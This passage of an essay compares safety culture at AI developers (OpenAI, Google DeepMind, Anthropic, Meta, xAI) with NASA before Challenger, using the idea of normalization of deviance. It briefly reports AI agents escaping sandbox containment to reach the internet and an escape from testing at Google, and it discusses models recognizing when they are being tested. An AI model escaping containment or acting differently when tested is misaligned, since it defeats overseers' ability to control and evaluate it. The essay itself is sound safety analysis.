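| Is it open about failure? | Mixed: it published a detailed report but was slow to tell an affected government | Closer to an HRO: it disclosed its own breaches and cannot veto METR's conclusions | Partial: Google has disclosed an escape from testing |

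OpenAI looks worst partly because outsiders know the most about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who criticizes its safety record, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, citing "very bad security" and sloppy training, but added that other companies were not much better. The lack of information about Google DeepMind should not count in its favour. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which of DeepMind's internal bodies can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

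How OpenAI treats outsiders who report faults is part of the evidence on how it handles dissent. In July the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's head of security wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. An officer on an aircraft carrier would more likely have congratulated them at once. The apology suggests that OpenAI understood this, but a nervous employee who saw the first reaction might already have decided not to report faults.

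In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's incident monitor. This case is also hard to classify. If those groups also build and sell models, OpenAI has become more like NASA, whose safety staff depended on the shuttle programme. But the change could help if it put safety specialists in every group and they kept the power to object. OpenAI later paused training and shelved a model, which shows that somebody there could still stop work.

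There is even less evidence about other American developers. The institute says that Meta undermines its reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could discourage dissent. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so that company may never have had much of a safety culture.

### How far the comparison with Challenger holds

Hindsight makes the warnings before *Challenger* look clearer than they were. Vaughan found that many seemed weak, mixed or routine at the time. The same caution applies to the emails at OpenAI as to its missed alerts, because the Times did not report how many other warnings executives received or how many came to nothing.

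This defence works better when the warnings were predictions than when staff had already seen the problem. NASA had damaged O-rings from earlier flights, and OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents had reached the internet. Neither organization had to guess which risks were real, because part of each accident had already happened.

Normalization of deviance, like other organizational causes of accidents, is too common to predict which organizations will have an accident. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found it in every industry examined, including aviation and nuclear power. They take this as evidence that AI developers will normalize deviance too, and they are probably right. But airlines also do this and still have very few fatal accidents, so it matters how far the deviance goes before somebody corrects it.

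A deeper problem is that deviance requires a standard. NASA's engineers knew what the joint was supposed to do and could measure how far it fell short. Much of AI development has no such standard, and Barkett and colleagues warn that current industry practice then becomes the baseline. For example, there is no established rule for when a model may help test itself. Anthropic's decision to let one do so may have been unwise, but it did not depart from an agreed practice.

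Some standards do exist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies. After the July attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts thought OpenAI's models might have crossed a line at which the company's own policy required it to pause their development temporarily. OpenAI also meant its sandbox to keep agents off the internet. That requirement is as clear as the requirement that an O-ring not leak, so the O-ring comparison is a good one for containment.

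Developers can also change a standard openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, announced the change and gave its reasons. An open change can still be drift. NASA formally reviewed and signed off on the damaged O-rings each time it accepted them. The useful test is whether a developer changed the standard because it had learned something about the danger or because the old standard had become inconvenient. Anthropic's main reason was that rivals would not stop, which has no bearing on how dangerous its models are.

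In one respect, AI developers are in a worse position than NASA was. NASA flew much the same booster joint every time, so its engineers could compare O-ring damage across flights more easily than developers can compare problems across successive models.

Boin and Schulman argue that NASA could never have been a high-reliability organization. An AI developer may likewise never become one and still avoid a disaster like *Challenger*.

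Anyone could test the comparison without hindsight by using the limits that OpenAI's training guidelines recommend on the extent to which models recognize that they are being tested. If a developer published such a limit, its next model exceeded it, and the developer then raised the limit without new evidence that the behavior was harmless, outsiders would have caught normalization of deviance before an accident.
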